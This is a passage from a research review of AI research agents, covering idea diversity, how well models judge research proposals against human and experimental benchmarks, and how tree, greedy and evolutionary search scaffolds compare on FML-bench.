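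The way the models used the papers helps explain the narrowing. Wang and colleagues removed one paper at a time and measured how much this changed the model's predictions for the words of a finished idea. In 79.3% of ideas, one or two of the eight papers had the most influence on every part, from the motivation to the plan for testing it. Ideas written from the same set also tended to rely on the same paper. A scaffold that asks for twenty ideas from a fixed reading list may therefore get twenty ideas based mainly on the same two abstracts. Changing the list between requests would get a wider range from the same model with little extra compute.

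Newer models need this help less. Wang and colleagues compared the 2025 and 2026 versions of four model families. Without literature, the 2026 versions produced more varied ideas on average, and supplying papers no longer gave an advantage. Their ideas without literature also scored somewhat lower on quality, though the model that scored quality agreed only weakly with three human raters.

### More elaborate frameworks

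If a model keeps returning to the same ideas when asked repeatedly, a scaffold might draw out more varied ones by having the model criticise its ideas, work through stages or debate with other agents. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared three such frameworks with a plain single request. AIScientist has a model revise its idea over several rounds of reflection. ResearchAgent works through the problem, the method and the experiments in separate stages, and has other agents score each stage. AgentLaboratory has a "postdoc" agent and a "PhD student" agent discuss a plan. All of them received the titles and abstracts of five papers from one research area and instructions to propose something new. AgentLaboratory's prompt asked for ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

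The researchers collected 37,802 usable ideas from six models across 19 areas of machine learning. They measured how varied the ideas were by the average cosine similarity between ideas in the same area, where a higher score means less variety. The AI ideas scored 0.82 to 0.84, while human-written papers in the same areas scored 0.77. The AI ideas were less varied than the human papers for every framework and every model.

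The title suggests that agents narrow the range of ideas, and they do compared with human papers. For scaffolds, the comparison that matters is between the elaborate frameworks and a single request, and the frameworks changed very little. Ideas from different frameworks were nearly as similar to each other (0.81 to 0.84) as ideas from the same one, so reflection, staged checks and debate mostly produced much the same ideas as one plain prompt.

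The ideas differed modestly in content. In 85.1% of them, the research question already appeared in the five papers the agent had read. This figure ranged from 79.0% for AIScientist to 88.4% for ResearchAgent. The agents varied their methods more than their questions. Given papers on training small language models, such an agent would be more likely to use one paper's optimizer in another paper's setup than to pose a question that none of the papers addressed.

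These results support the view that models' ideas cluster for reasons a scaffold can't easily fix, but less strongly than they first appear to. All six models were small (0.8 billion to 35 billion parameters), and a framework that relies on self-criticism may need a model that is good at it. Each run also started from its five papers without seeing the ideas from earlier runs, so the models weren't asked for a varied set. Part of the gap with human papers may also come from style, since embeddings reflect wording as well as content, and hundreds of research groups write less alike than six models do.

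The choice of scaffold has a more visible effect with newer models. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* reports that, on 40 topics, its own ideation agent proposed more novel methods than either a single request or the ideation stage of The AI Scientist. With GPT-5.4, The AI Scientist's ideas were among the most feasible but were the least original of any system in the comparison, including the single request. So a more elaborate scaffold can lower originality, perhaps because each round of criticism pushes the idea towards something the agent can reliably carry out.

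Most tests would miss effects like these. *AgentIdeaBench* (2026) points out that almost all evaluations of models' research ideas use a single elicitation protocol. In its own static setting, where the model works from a fixed dossier, the best scores level off among the newest models. On its own, that plateau could equally mean that ideation has stopped improving or that the protocol is limiting the scores.

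### Generating ideas together

When a scaffold sends the same request twenty times, the model writes each reply without seeing the others, so it can't deliberately avoid repeating an idea. Coordinated generation addresses this by having the model produce a set of ideas together and requiring them to differ.

*OR-Agent* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches for rules of thumb for optimisation problems such as packing and routing. When the system extends a solution, one of its agents writes all the follow-up ideas in a single call. The prompt contains the parent solution, a record of what the system has already tried, and instructions to propose ideas that explore different directions, cover different possible improvements and can each be tested separately.

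The paper gives an example of each approach for a packing problem. The five independent ideas all begin with nearly the same words. Each ranks items by value relative to weight and discards the heavy ones, and they differ mainly in where to set the cutoff. Testing all five would have meant running five experiments on one idea. In the joint list, the cutoff idea appears once, and the other four ideas change how the program measures weight or penalise items that use up too much of one resource.

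The joint list is clearly better, but it is less varied than it looks because four of its five ideas still adjust the same ratio of value to weight. An instruction to be different leaves the model to judge what counts as different, so it may produce variations that a specialist would group together.

Liu and colleagues mention two drawbacks of having a model write its ideas together in one reply. The descriptions are much shorter, and the amount of text the model can handle at once limits how many ideas fit. They also don't report how much coordination contributes. Their system beat four others on average across 12 problems, but it differs from them in many ways, and the experiments that varied individual parts of the system did not vary coordination. The printed lists illustrate the effect but can't show how large it usually is.

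Better evidence that joint requests help comes from tasks other than research. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas from GPT-4o, found that variety dropped sharply when each idea came from a separate session. Assigning different personas or adding practical constraints increased variety, but people working without AI still produced the most varied ideas. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the greatest variety when the model both adopted personas and worked through a series of reasoning steps. Product ideas are easier to vary than research directions, since nearly any household object can be the start of one. GPT-4o is also an old model.

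A model can always make its ideas more varied by adding silly ones. *IDEAgent* (2026) therefore searches for ideas that are both good and diverse, on the grounds that systems that pursue only quality tend to produce near-copies, while those that pursue only diversity tend to produce many trivial and unsound ideas.

### Whether variety improves results

Variety in proposals matters mainly if it leads to better research. The largest test of whether it does is the MLE-bench study by Audran-Reiss and colleagues. They analysed about 11,000 runs on all 75 competitions with six models and two scaffolds, which took 264,000 GPU hours. Both scaffolds first draft up to five solutions to a task, then improve them by search. The researchers measured how varied those first drafts were.

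They recorded the type of model that each draft planned to train, such as a decision-tree method or a neural network for images, and calculated the Shannon entropy of the choices:

H = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the share of drafts that use type i. H is 0 if every draft uses the same type, 3 if the drafts divide evenly among eight types, and 4 if they divide evenly among sixteen. The agents' H values ranged from roughly 2.5 to 4.5.

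Agents with higher entropy tended to win more medals, which they earn by scoring as well as the better human competitors. The correlation was 0.57, or 0.72 when the researchers used average score instead of medals. However, the plot shows two clusters. OpenAI's o3 and its two open-weight models had varied drafts and many medals, while the other three models had less varied drafts and fewer medals. Stronger models may be both more varied and better at everything else, which would produce the correlation even if variety had no effect. The entropy calculation also pools drafts from all the tasks, so an agent can raise its entropy by matching the method to the task, such as using tree-based models for tables and image networks for photographs. A second measure avoids this by counting the distinct types among the five drafts for a single task. The stronger models averaged 3.5 types and the weaker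 ones 2.8.

o3's first drafts were less varied in AIDE than in one of the researchers' own scaffolds. Two types accounted for 70% of the drafts in AIDE, while the four most common types together made up 68% in the other scaffold. Someone who had seen o3 only in AIDE would have underestimated the range of ideas it can propose.

Audran-Reiss and colleagues tested whether variety causes better results by changing the prompts to reduce it. Their normal scaffolds encourage variety by showing the model descriptions of its earlier drafts, asking for a simple first idea and more complex later ones, and telling it to vary its approach. Showing the earlier drafts is a step-by-step version of coordinated generation, and it leaves room for a full description of each idea. For the comparison, the researchers removed the requests for variety and rising complexity, and used the descriptions to ask for similar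 ideas instead. They ran both versions with DeepSeek R1 on 22 tasks, ten times each.

As intended, the prompt increased the share of tasks on which an agent used no more than two types in its first five drafts, from 40% to 70%. The share of attempts that won a medal fell from 45.5% to 38.6% under the scaffold with greedy search, and from 47.0% to 38.6% under the one with a more exploratory tree search.

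This is the clearest causal evidence available that the range of first ideas affects an agent's results, but two details limit what we can conclude from it about research directions. The researchers compared the normal scaffolds with deliberately narrow ones, so they showed that discouraging variety does harm, but not whether encouraging more than the normal amount would help. The low-variety agents also lost the advice to start simple, which could have hurt them by itself.

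About half of the fall in medals came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. In these, the low-variety agents kept trying to use the same language model, T5, and running out of time. The normal agents sometimes made the same mistake, but they had other drafts to fall back on. Much of the benefit of variety was therefore that agents could still succeed when one plan failed in execution. Having five different plans helps an agent that can't reliably carry out any one of them, even if it has no idea which is the most promising.

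That kind of benefit should shrink as agents get better at engineering, and DeepSeek R1 is well behind current models. But Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect variety to matter more in future, because agents that can implement nearly anything will be limited by the ideas they think of. *FML-bench* (2025) offers some support, finding that among agents with the same underlying model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. In both benchmarks, though, the agent could see from a score which of its ideas had worked.

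## Whether models recognise good directions when asked directly

An agent with a varied list of proposals but no score for them has to judge them itself. Researchers can test this judgment separately from the scaffold by showing a model two proposals and asking which is better. If the model ranks proposals well but still pursues bad directions as an agent, the scaffold is failing to use the model's judgment. More planning time will do little to help a model that ranks them badly.

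Tests that directly ask models to judge research directions are fairly new. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that benchmarks rarely check whether a model can judge an idea's viability before anyone spends time and compute on it. It is also hard to establish which proposal is better. Researchers have used expert opinion, citations and experimental results, and models do much better by some of these standards than by others.

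### Agreement with experienced researchers

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) compared models' preferences with those of AI safety researchers in *TASTE*. They started from 93 proposals that people had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have motivated these proposals, and the team added some of its own. For each of the 45 questions the team kept, a scaffold around the same model wrote 80 new proposals and cut them down to three, mostly by having models grade them.

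Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the results from 1 to 5. Four of them read the proposals for each question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers from different pairs agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, they agreed 68% of the time, counting only preferences held with strong confidence.

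For the benchmark, the team kept pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often any one proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Other researchers, who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher, preferred the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

The nineteen models scored between 41% and 60%, and guessing would score 50% on average. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, Claude Opus 5 scored 51%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48%. Each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way. If all nineteen models had been guessing, the highest score would probably still have been close to 60%, so the ranking alone is weak evidence that any of them can do the task.

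Fable 5's score rose with reasoning effort, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest. It was also the only model that improved with effort when models scored proposals one at a time. Giving Fable 5 the researchers' scoring guide raised its score from 46% to 60%. Adding examples of researchers' past judgments to the guide raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 48% to 54% but lowered Opus 5 from 51% to 41%. In their written explanations, models given examples often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like.

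Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs that came from different questions. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, it got only 31% right when it could see the question and 47% when it could not. Across five leading models, hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on average. The models tended to favour whichever proposal answered the question more directly, although this went against the scoring guide. The same-question pairs matter most for scaffolds because an agent choosing among ideas for its own task also has the task description in view. A scaffold might get better rankings by leaving the description out, but 18 pairs are very few, and Fable 5 was still close to chance without the question.

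*TASTE* may understate what models can recognise. Models had already helped to discard 77 of every 80 proposals, so those that a model could easily recognise as weak probably never reached the test. The labels also depend heavily on one researcher, who supplied 38 of the 92. Researchers had 90 minutes for a first reading of fifteen proposals, or six minutes each. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The human figure is also limited to pairs on which one researcher was already sure.

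### Choosing one proposal out of 64

Suppose an agent has written 64 proposals and exactly one is good. (The coverage formula gives the chance that a list contains at least one good proposal, which we assume here.) If the agent chooses at random, it has a 1 in 64 chance (1.6%) of picking the good one.

Now suppose that the agent labels each proposal good or bad and is right with probability a, whichever kind it is reading. It then picks at random from the proposals it has approved. Its chance of picking the good one is approximately

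a / (64 × (1 − a))

At 77% accuracy, the agent usually approves the good proposal but also approves 14 or 15 of the 63 bad ones, so the good one is hard to pick out.

| Accuracy | Chance of picking the good proposal | Proposals approved, on average | Chance that the good one is among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 1.6% | 32 | 50% |
| 60% | 2.3% | 26 | 60% |
| 77% | 5.2% | 15 | 77% |
| 90% | 14% | 7 | 90% |

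The table is only an illustration, because the 60% and 77% come from TASTE, which measured choices between two proposals rather than judgments of a single proposal. An agent that graded each proposal on a scale would also do somewhat better than one that only approves or rejects.

Even so, a judge as good as TASTE's researchers would nearly always miss the good proposal if it had only one choice, but would be much more useful for making a shortlist. If the agent can test the judge's top 15 proposals, and the tests are reliable, it finds the good one about 77% of the time, compared with 23% for 15 chosen at random. The same accuracy therefore helps far more in a scaffold that lets the agent test a shortlist than in one that makes it commit to a direction immediately.

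People also find it difficult to choose the best proposals from a long list. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues generated 40 proposals with a different scaffold and chose the two they thought best. They entered both in the real selection for the fellowship without telling the selectors that a model had written them. One ranked 37th out of 74, and the other came last.

### Citations as a measure of value

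*TastyBench* (2025), an earlier test of research taste, defines taste broadly as the judgment behind a researcher's open-ended decisions, from picking a problem to choosing how to approach it. The benchmark covers only the choice of project. It measures a project's value by citation velocity, the rate at which the resulting paper gathers citations.

The benchmark starts with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, each with at least 20 citations. It keeps the 38 that proposed new algorithms for tasks such as mathematics and coding, and ranks them by how quickly they gathered citations in their first 15 months. One model summarises each paper's core idea without its results, and a second model compares the ideas in pairs. These comparisons are converted into a ranking with the Elo system, which is used to rate chess players. The benchmark then measures how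 well this ranking correlates with the ranking by citations.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when they were told that citations were the only goal. The creators tried longer summaries on 25 of the papers, but these did not help much. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 (1 would be perfect) when given each paper's whole introduction and methods section, but those sections often discuss the results. The creators concluded that these models, now about a year old, do not have superhuman research taste, but were reluctant to call it worse than human.

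That caution is sensible, because the creators suspect that citations are a flawed proxy. A paper's citations depend partly on who published it, when it appeared and whether the method worked, and a summary of the idea includes none of these. Requiring at least 20 citations also removed most of the failures, so the models had to rank successes. A commenter on *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, another version of the same post, asked whether a human researcher could score well on the measure. Without a human score, a low correlation could mean that the models lack judgment or that nobody could do the task.

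### Ratings before and after the experiments

Even expert opinion is a questionable standard if experts can't tell from a proposal how the project will turn out. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas for new prompting methods, each spending 103 hours on average. The researchers chose a topic but received an idea at random. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. Expert reviewers had already rated all the written proposals, and 58 reviewers then rated the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

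The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, were:

| | AI ideas, on paper | Human ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out | Human ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures before the experiments, but lower afterwards. With only 43 projects, the final gap isn't statistically significant, but scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every measure.

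The correlations are more discouraging than the averages for choosing among ideas. An idea's overall rating on paper correlated with its overall rating after execution at −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. For excitement, the correlation for AI ideas was −0.32, so the more exciting proposals tended, if anything, to become the less exciting projects. These numbers are rough, with about twenty ideas in each group, and disagreement among reviewers lowers any correlation of this kind. Even so, the ratings would have been little help in choosing a project from this set.

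The reviewers' comments explain some of the change. Many reviewers who read only the proposals assumed that the method would work, and one wrote that a proposal would be exciting enough to publish if the experiments showed significant improvements. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements that the earlier reviewers had almost entirely overlooked. Some of the AI proposals depended on impractical steps. Six included plans for human evaluations, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

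Judgements of ideas on paper, whether by people or models, are therefore likely to be wrong often. A model that matched every researcher's preference in TASTE might still choose projects that fail, and a model that disagreed with the researchers might sometimes be right. Nobody has carried out the TASTE proposals to check. The AI ideas in the execution study came from a model that is now very old, so the fall in their ratings may not apply to newer models. But the ratings of human ideas on paper were also poor predictors of how those projects turned out.

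### Predicting results

An alternative is to ask which idea will work better and compare the answer with experiments. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a test of 1,585 pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of getting a model to ignore its safety training. The better idea was the one that won on more benchmarks. (Jiaxin Wen is also the first author of Anthropic's work on automated weak-to-strong research.)

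GPT-4.1 scored 52% when comparing pairs of ideas, even with relevant papers to read, and the researchers describe the models they tested without special training as no better than random guessing. However, they asked about each pair twice, once in each order, and counted inconsistent answers as wrong. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25% under this rule, so 52% may reflect a little judgment mixed with sensitivity to order.

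After fine-tuning (further training) on 6,000 earlier pairs, GPT-4.1 scored 77%. The same training raised GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, only from 45% to 54%, which suggests that it drew on knowledge GPT-4.1 already had. If light training counts as elicitation, GPT-4.1's result looks like hidden ability. But 6,000 labelled examples can also teach a model a good deal. Neither prompting nor retrieved papers had produced the same accuracy, so scaffold changes alone probably wouldn't have revealed the ability.

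The sample of 45 pairs was barely large enough to compare the trained system with people. The system was right on 64% of the pairs, and the majority vote of five experts was right on 49%. The best expert on each topic, chosen after the fact, reached 60%, two pairs fewer than the system. The system was also about 64% accurate on a separate set of unpublished ideas.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) likewise reports that fine-tuned small models match or beat frontier models at this kind of forecast. It does not yet establish that these forecasts are useful for shortlisting ideas.

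Claude Opus 5, a newer model, did considerably better without any special training. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 2,653 real experiments from nine research setups, including the training of several small language models. They gave the model a description of a setup and a proposed change, and asked how much the change would improve the result. They then tested whether its predictions could pick three good changes out of sixteen. They measured regret, the improvement lost by missing the best of the sixteen.

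On a small language model called OLMo3-100M, three random picks lost 0.0132 bits per byte on average. When Opus 5 had only the descriptions, its picks lost 0.0028, nearly four-fifths less than the random picks. When it also had the records of 320 earlier experiments, its picks lost 0.0007. The benefit varied a lot, and when the task was to make a model run faster, Opus 5's picks without the records lost only about a sixth less than random ones.

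One example comes from Nanochat, the training code on which Karpathy's autoresearch project is based. The candidate was a variant of Muon, an optimizer that had usually helped in the other setups but that Nanochat already used. A simple statistical method based on similar past experiments predicted an improvement of 0.018. Opus 5, without any records of past experiments, predicted that the variant would make the result 0.035 worse, and the measured result was 0.036 worse.

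Records of past results helped much more than extra reasoning. On OLMo3-100M, raising Opus 5 from its lowest to its highest reasoning effort increased the correlation between its predicted rankings and the actual ones from 0.61 to 0.65. Giving it the records at the lowest effort raised the correlation to 0.89. All thirteen models tested improved with the records, and the weakest model with records slightly outperformed the strongest model without them.

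This matters for scaffold design because autoresearch produces roughly 320 experiments in three nights. If a scaffold keeps only the current best solution and doesn't show the model what failed, the model lacks the information that would most improve its next choice. Showing the records could count as uncovering ability or as supplying help, depending partly on who ran the experiments, since an agent that reads its own log is using evidence it gathered.

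The results differ from TASTE's partly because the kind of choice was different. Opus 5 was at chance on the safety proposals but could tell a promising training change from a poor one. The training changes were concrete, had a fixed metric, and ranged from clearly harmful to clearly helpful. Choosing among them resembles choosing the next experiment more than choosing a research question, so this success doesn't show that models can recognise a good open-ended direction.

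### From recognising to acting

A model that can recognise the better of two directions may still work on the worse one if its scaffold never prompts it to compare them, or if the agent doesn't act on the comparison. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, tested a scaffold that prompts for such a comparison and acts on the result. Their agent could propose many more solutions than it could run, so they added a language model, with no further training, to choose which ones to run. The agent's average score on a machine-learning benchmark rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the choosing model could also run small pilot experiments. Both versions took about 15 hours to match what the unguided agent achieved in 24.

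This is good evidence that an ordinary agent loop can fail to use a model's helpful judgment, provided that the model choosing between solutions is no stronger than the one writing them. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found something similar, although the models' judgments were only modestly accurate. Given a checked analysis of the data, models picked the better of two machine-learning solutions 61.5% of the time. An agent that used such predictions to decide what to run reached good solutions six times faster than agents that ran everything, and its final results were 6% better. As in the example with 64 proposals, unreliable judgments were useful because experiments could catch the mistakes.

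All these agents could use a score to correct their choices, and they mostly had to decide what to try next. Preference tests don't cover the decision to abandon a direction as results arrive. In TASTE, a model reads two finished proposals and gives one verdict. An agent has to judge the direction it is already following from partial results that may have several explanations, and decide how many more runs to do to find out which explanation is right.

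The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested started from reasonable hypotheses but went wrong at this stage. A model could score well on every test of written proposals and still fail in the same way.

Wang, Liu and colleagues came closest to testing choices over time. In each of eight rounds, the model could see the results of earlier picks and chose three of sixteen new candidates to run. Starting with records from the same setup raised the best improvement found by 15.8%, and records from other setups raised it by 11.6%. But the candidates came from outside, and every experiment began from the same unchanged system, so the model never had to give up a line of work built up over several rounds. The researchers warn that better predictions don't guarantee more effective research.

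## Whether tree search and evolutionary search find better directions

An agent that builds on its own results must repeatedly choose which earlier attempt to extend. In most research scaffolds, a search algorithm makes this choice, usually by comparing scores, and the model only writes the next edit. If agents settle on weak directions because their scaffolds follow one line of work too closely, an algorithm that explores several lines should lead the same model to better results.

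### How the algorithms choose what to extend

These algorithms treat a run as a tree in which each node is one version of the code and its score. When the model edits a node's code, the new version becomes that node's child. A branch is a node and all its descendants. In the autoresearch project, one branch might tune the learning rate while another tries a new optimizer.

Greedy search, which Karpathy's loop uses, keeps only one node, the best code so far. If the agent tries an optimizer without tuning it and the result doesn't beat that code, the scaffold keeps no copy of the attempt to return to.

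AIDE starts by drafting several solutions from scratch, and it keeps every solution as a node in a tree. At each later step, it normally picks the best-scoring node in the whole tree and asks the model for one improvement. With a fixed probability, it instead picks a crashed node at random and asks for a repair. An idea that crashes can therefore still be repaired, but an optimizer that runs and scores poorly will probably never be developed further, because AIDE normally builds on the best-scoring node.

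*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages in a run of The AI Scientist v2: getting a basic version to work, tuning its hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), carrying out the main research plan, and removing parts of the method to find out which ones matter. Each stage runs its own best-first tree search, which extends the most promising node found so far, wherever it is in the tree. At the end of a stage, a language model picks one node as the starting point for the next stage, and the agent abandons the other branches. The agent also keeps a journal of what worked and what failed, and includes it in later prompts.

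Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games, deliberately gives some attempts to branches that are not in the lead. AIRA, another research agent, chooses among branches with a rule called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). UCT gives branch i the value

average score of branch i + c × √(ln N / nᵢ)

and extends the branch with the highest value. Here nᵢ is the number of attempts on that branch, N is the number of attempts on all the branches it competes with, and c is a constant that the designer sets. The square root is a bonus for branches with few attempts, and it shrinks as a branch gets more of them.

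Suppose the learning-rate branch averages 0.60 after 16 attempts and the optimizer branch averages 0.50 after 4, on a scale from 0 for the worst result so far to 1 for the best. N is 20. With c = 0.5, the values are:

- learning rate: 0.60 + 0.5 × √(ln 20 / 16) ≈ 0.82
- optimizer: 0.50 + 0.5 × √(ln 20 / 4) ≈ 0.93

UCT extends the optimizer branch, although its average is lower. If the optimizer attempts keep averaging 0.50, UCT gives that branch four more before the learning-rate branch again has the higher score. With c = 0.1, UCT would have chosen the learning-rate branch immediately, because its score would have been 0.64 against 0.59 for the optimizer. So whoever sets c partly decides how long the agent keeps trying an unproven idea.

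Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs. OpenEvolve, an open-source example, divides its population into groups called islands. Each island sorts its programs into a grid by their length and by how much they differ from other programs, and each cell keeps only its best program. A long, unusual program therefore competes only with others like it. To make a new program, OpenEvolve prompts the model to modify an existing one. It picks one of the best programs overall 70% of the time, a random one from the island 20% of the time, and one chosen with a preference for high scores 10% of the time. OpenEvolve occasionally copies each island's best programs to neighbouring islands.

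Except in the AI Scientist v2, where a language model helps steer the search, these rules select using only numbers, not training logs. Wen and colleagues objected to evolutionary search for this reason.

### The algorithms compared with one model

Search algorithms are hard to compare when each comes with its own code editor and tools. The May 2026 version of *FML-bench* gives six agents the same editor and tools. It has 18 tasks from 10 areas of machine learning, such as defending a model against poisoned training data or making it forget particular facts. Each task comes with a research codebase, a standard method to improve on, a score and a list of files the agent may edit.

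All six agents used GPT-5.4 and attempted every task three times, which makes 324 runs. A run lasted 100 steps, and a step was one execution of the task's validation command, so an agent could deliberate between experiments without using up steps. A shared editor made each change with a single call to the model. The agents saw only validation scores, and at the end of each run the researchers tested the best validated code once on separate data. For tasks where a higher score is better, they calculated

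improvement = max(0, (final score − baseline score) / |best possible score − worst possible score|)

An agent that raised accuracy from 60% to 70% would score 0.10, and one that finished below the baseline would score 0.

| Agent | Search algorithm | Average improvement | Average when only the best of three runs counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | Best-first tree search in four stages | 0.193 | 0.245 |
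| Autoresearch | Greedy | 0.192 | 0.239 |
| AIDE | Improves the leader, sometimes repairs a crash | 0.178 | 0.235 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary | 0.151 | 0.190 |
| AI Scientist v1 | Lists ideas in advance, then works through each separately | 0.132 | 0.149 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search with UCT | 0.132 | 0.180 |

The most elaborate algorithm and the simplest one performed almost equally well. If greedy search had kept GPT-5.4 from finding much better directions, at least one of the broader searches should have done clearly better on average, and none did.

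The ranking is uncertain because results varied a lot between runs. In one task, a network learns to recognise handwritten digits in several batches without forgetting the earlier ones. The AI Scientist v2 averaged 0.349 on this task, with a standard deviation of 0.339 and a best run of 0.727. With only three runs, chance on this one task could easily move the agent's overall average by 0.01, about ten times the gap between the two leaders.

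A few tasks also account for much of the larger gaps. About 80% of Autoresearch's lead over AIRA comes from the digit task and a privacy task, in which the agent has to make it harder for an attacker to tell which images a model was trained on. On the privacy task, Autoresearch, AIDE and the AI Scientist v2 averaged between 0.48 and 0.58, while the other three agents averaged 0.03 or less. The low scores were consistent across runs, so those three agents apparently missed something that the others found. But a lead that comes mostly from two tasks is weak evidence that greedy search is generally better than UCT.

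AIRA may also have ranked low because the runs were too short. It made nearly a third of its gains in the second half of its steps, the largest share of any agent, so it might have caught up with more time. A search that tries unproven branches needs enough steps left to build on what it finds there.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed each agent's code editor, literature search, automatic plot analysis and repeated trials with different random seeds. They warn that this may understate how well the complete agents perform. They also rewrote Autoresearch, normally a coding agent that follows program.md, as a fixed program that calls a model for ideas. The results are therefore more informative about search rules than about the scaffolds people use.

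The version of the AI Scientist v2 in *FML-bench* gives the model less influence over directions than the original did. In the system that Lu and colleagues describe, GPT-4o guides the choice of which working node to extend, based on several factors. The *FML-bench* version always extends the best-scoring node within each stage. So the comparison can't show whether a model with more control over the branches would have chosen better ones.

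### Switching to a broader search

Greedy search did well on average, but its results were uneven. Autoresearch came first or last on ten of the 18 tasks. *FML-bench* suggests that greedy search works when many small edits raise the score and stalls when few do. To check this, the paper split the tasks in half by how quickly gains accumulated as the agents' code moved away from the baseline. On the nine tasks where gains accumulated faster, Autoresearch had the highest average, 0.349. On the other nine, it averaged 0.035, about half the AI Scientist v2's 0.067.

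The explanation is plausible, but the researchers used the runs' own results to divide the tasks. Two tasks also account for almost the entire gap on the harder half. The AI Scientist v2 beat Autoresearch 0.245 to 0.067 on building a digit classifier that still works when the digits' colours become misleading, and 0.113 to 0.003 on improving learning from unlabelled images. The two agents' totals on the remaining seven tasks are nearly equal.

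The researchers then built a seventh agent, AdaptiveSearch, which starts as Autoresearch and changes its method if progress stops. It records the best improvement found so far, and from step 51 onwards it calculates

slope = (best improvement now − best improvement 50 steps ago) / 50

If the slope is 0.0005 or less, AdaptiveSearch permanently switches to a broader search. Greedy search therefore continues only if it gains more than 0.025 in 50 steps. If more than 30 steps are left, the agent starts three branches from the three best versions of the code. If fewer are left, it starts one or two. It then works on the branches in turn and applies the greedy rule separately within each.

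Suppose a run gains 0.10 at step 20 and nothing afterwards. The agent switches at step 70, after 50 steps without improvement, and splits the remaining 30 steps between two branches.

AdaptiveSearch averaged 0.208 and came first or second in both halves of the benchmark. But its lead over the AI Scientist v2 is only 0.015, and the variation between runs implies a standard error of roughly 0.013 on the AI Scientist v2's average alone, so the lead could easily be luck. The researchers also designed AdaptiveSearch after studying the other six agents, and one of its settings depends on how far the code had moved from the baseline in those earlier runs. They then evaluated it on the same 18 tasks, so new tasks would be a better test.

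Even if the gain is real, the tree structure may not have caused it. AdaptiveSearch requires the first idea on each branch to use a different mechanism, such as another family of algorithms, and doesn't accept a change of hyperparameters. It later prompts the model to try deeper changes if it has stayed near the baseline, or to return to its last successful direction if its attempts have scattered. These prompts guide the choice of direction but contain no answers to the tasks. If they caused the improvement, GPT-5.4 could already propose better changes, but the plain greedy loop had not elicited them. Testing an agent with the same branches but without these prompts would help show whether they did, but the researchers don't report such a test.

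### Whether varied attempts still help

The earlier version of *FML-bench*, first published in October 2025, linked more diverse attempts to better results. The May 2026 version reports no significant link. The two versions disagree partly because they measure diversity differently.

The earlier version converted each program into an embedding and measured the embeddings' average distance from their centre. The new version keeps this measure, now called spread, but bases its main finding on uniqueness, which is the number of clusters of similar programs divided by the number of valid attempts. The two measures can rank agents very differently. OpenEvolve had the highest uniqueness of the six agents but the lowest spread, because it produced many slightly different programs that all stayed close to the starting code.

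Final improvement had a correlation of 0.01 with uniqueness (p = 0.82) and 0.09 with spread (p = 0.09). Neither correlation is significant. The link is much weaker than in the earlier version, but less clearly zero than the headline suggests.

The design of the experiment also changed. The earlier version had eight tasks and three agents with different tools. The AI Scientist and AIDE ran with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Claude Code ran with Claude Opus 4.1. The AI Scientist completed all its assigned steps, but AIDE completed 54% to 69% and Claude Code completed 7%, partly because the model often ended the run itself. An agent that stops after seven attempts has little room to try different approaches or find a good result. Early stopping alone could therefore produce a positive correlation between diversity and performance.

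The researchers also used a generous statistical standard, reporting positive correlations on five of the eight tasks but counting any with a p-value below 0.15. The correlation of 0.84 on the digit-learning task is hard to dismiss as chance, but the 0.40 on learning image features (p = 0.14) could easily be chance.

The newer analysis has a different weakness because it pools runs from all 18 tasks. Every agent's average improvement was at least 0.79 on the task about forgetting facts, but no agent's was more than 0.014 on one of the image-classification tasks. Differences that large between tasks could easily hide a modest benefit of diversity within each task.

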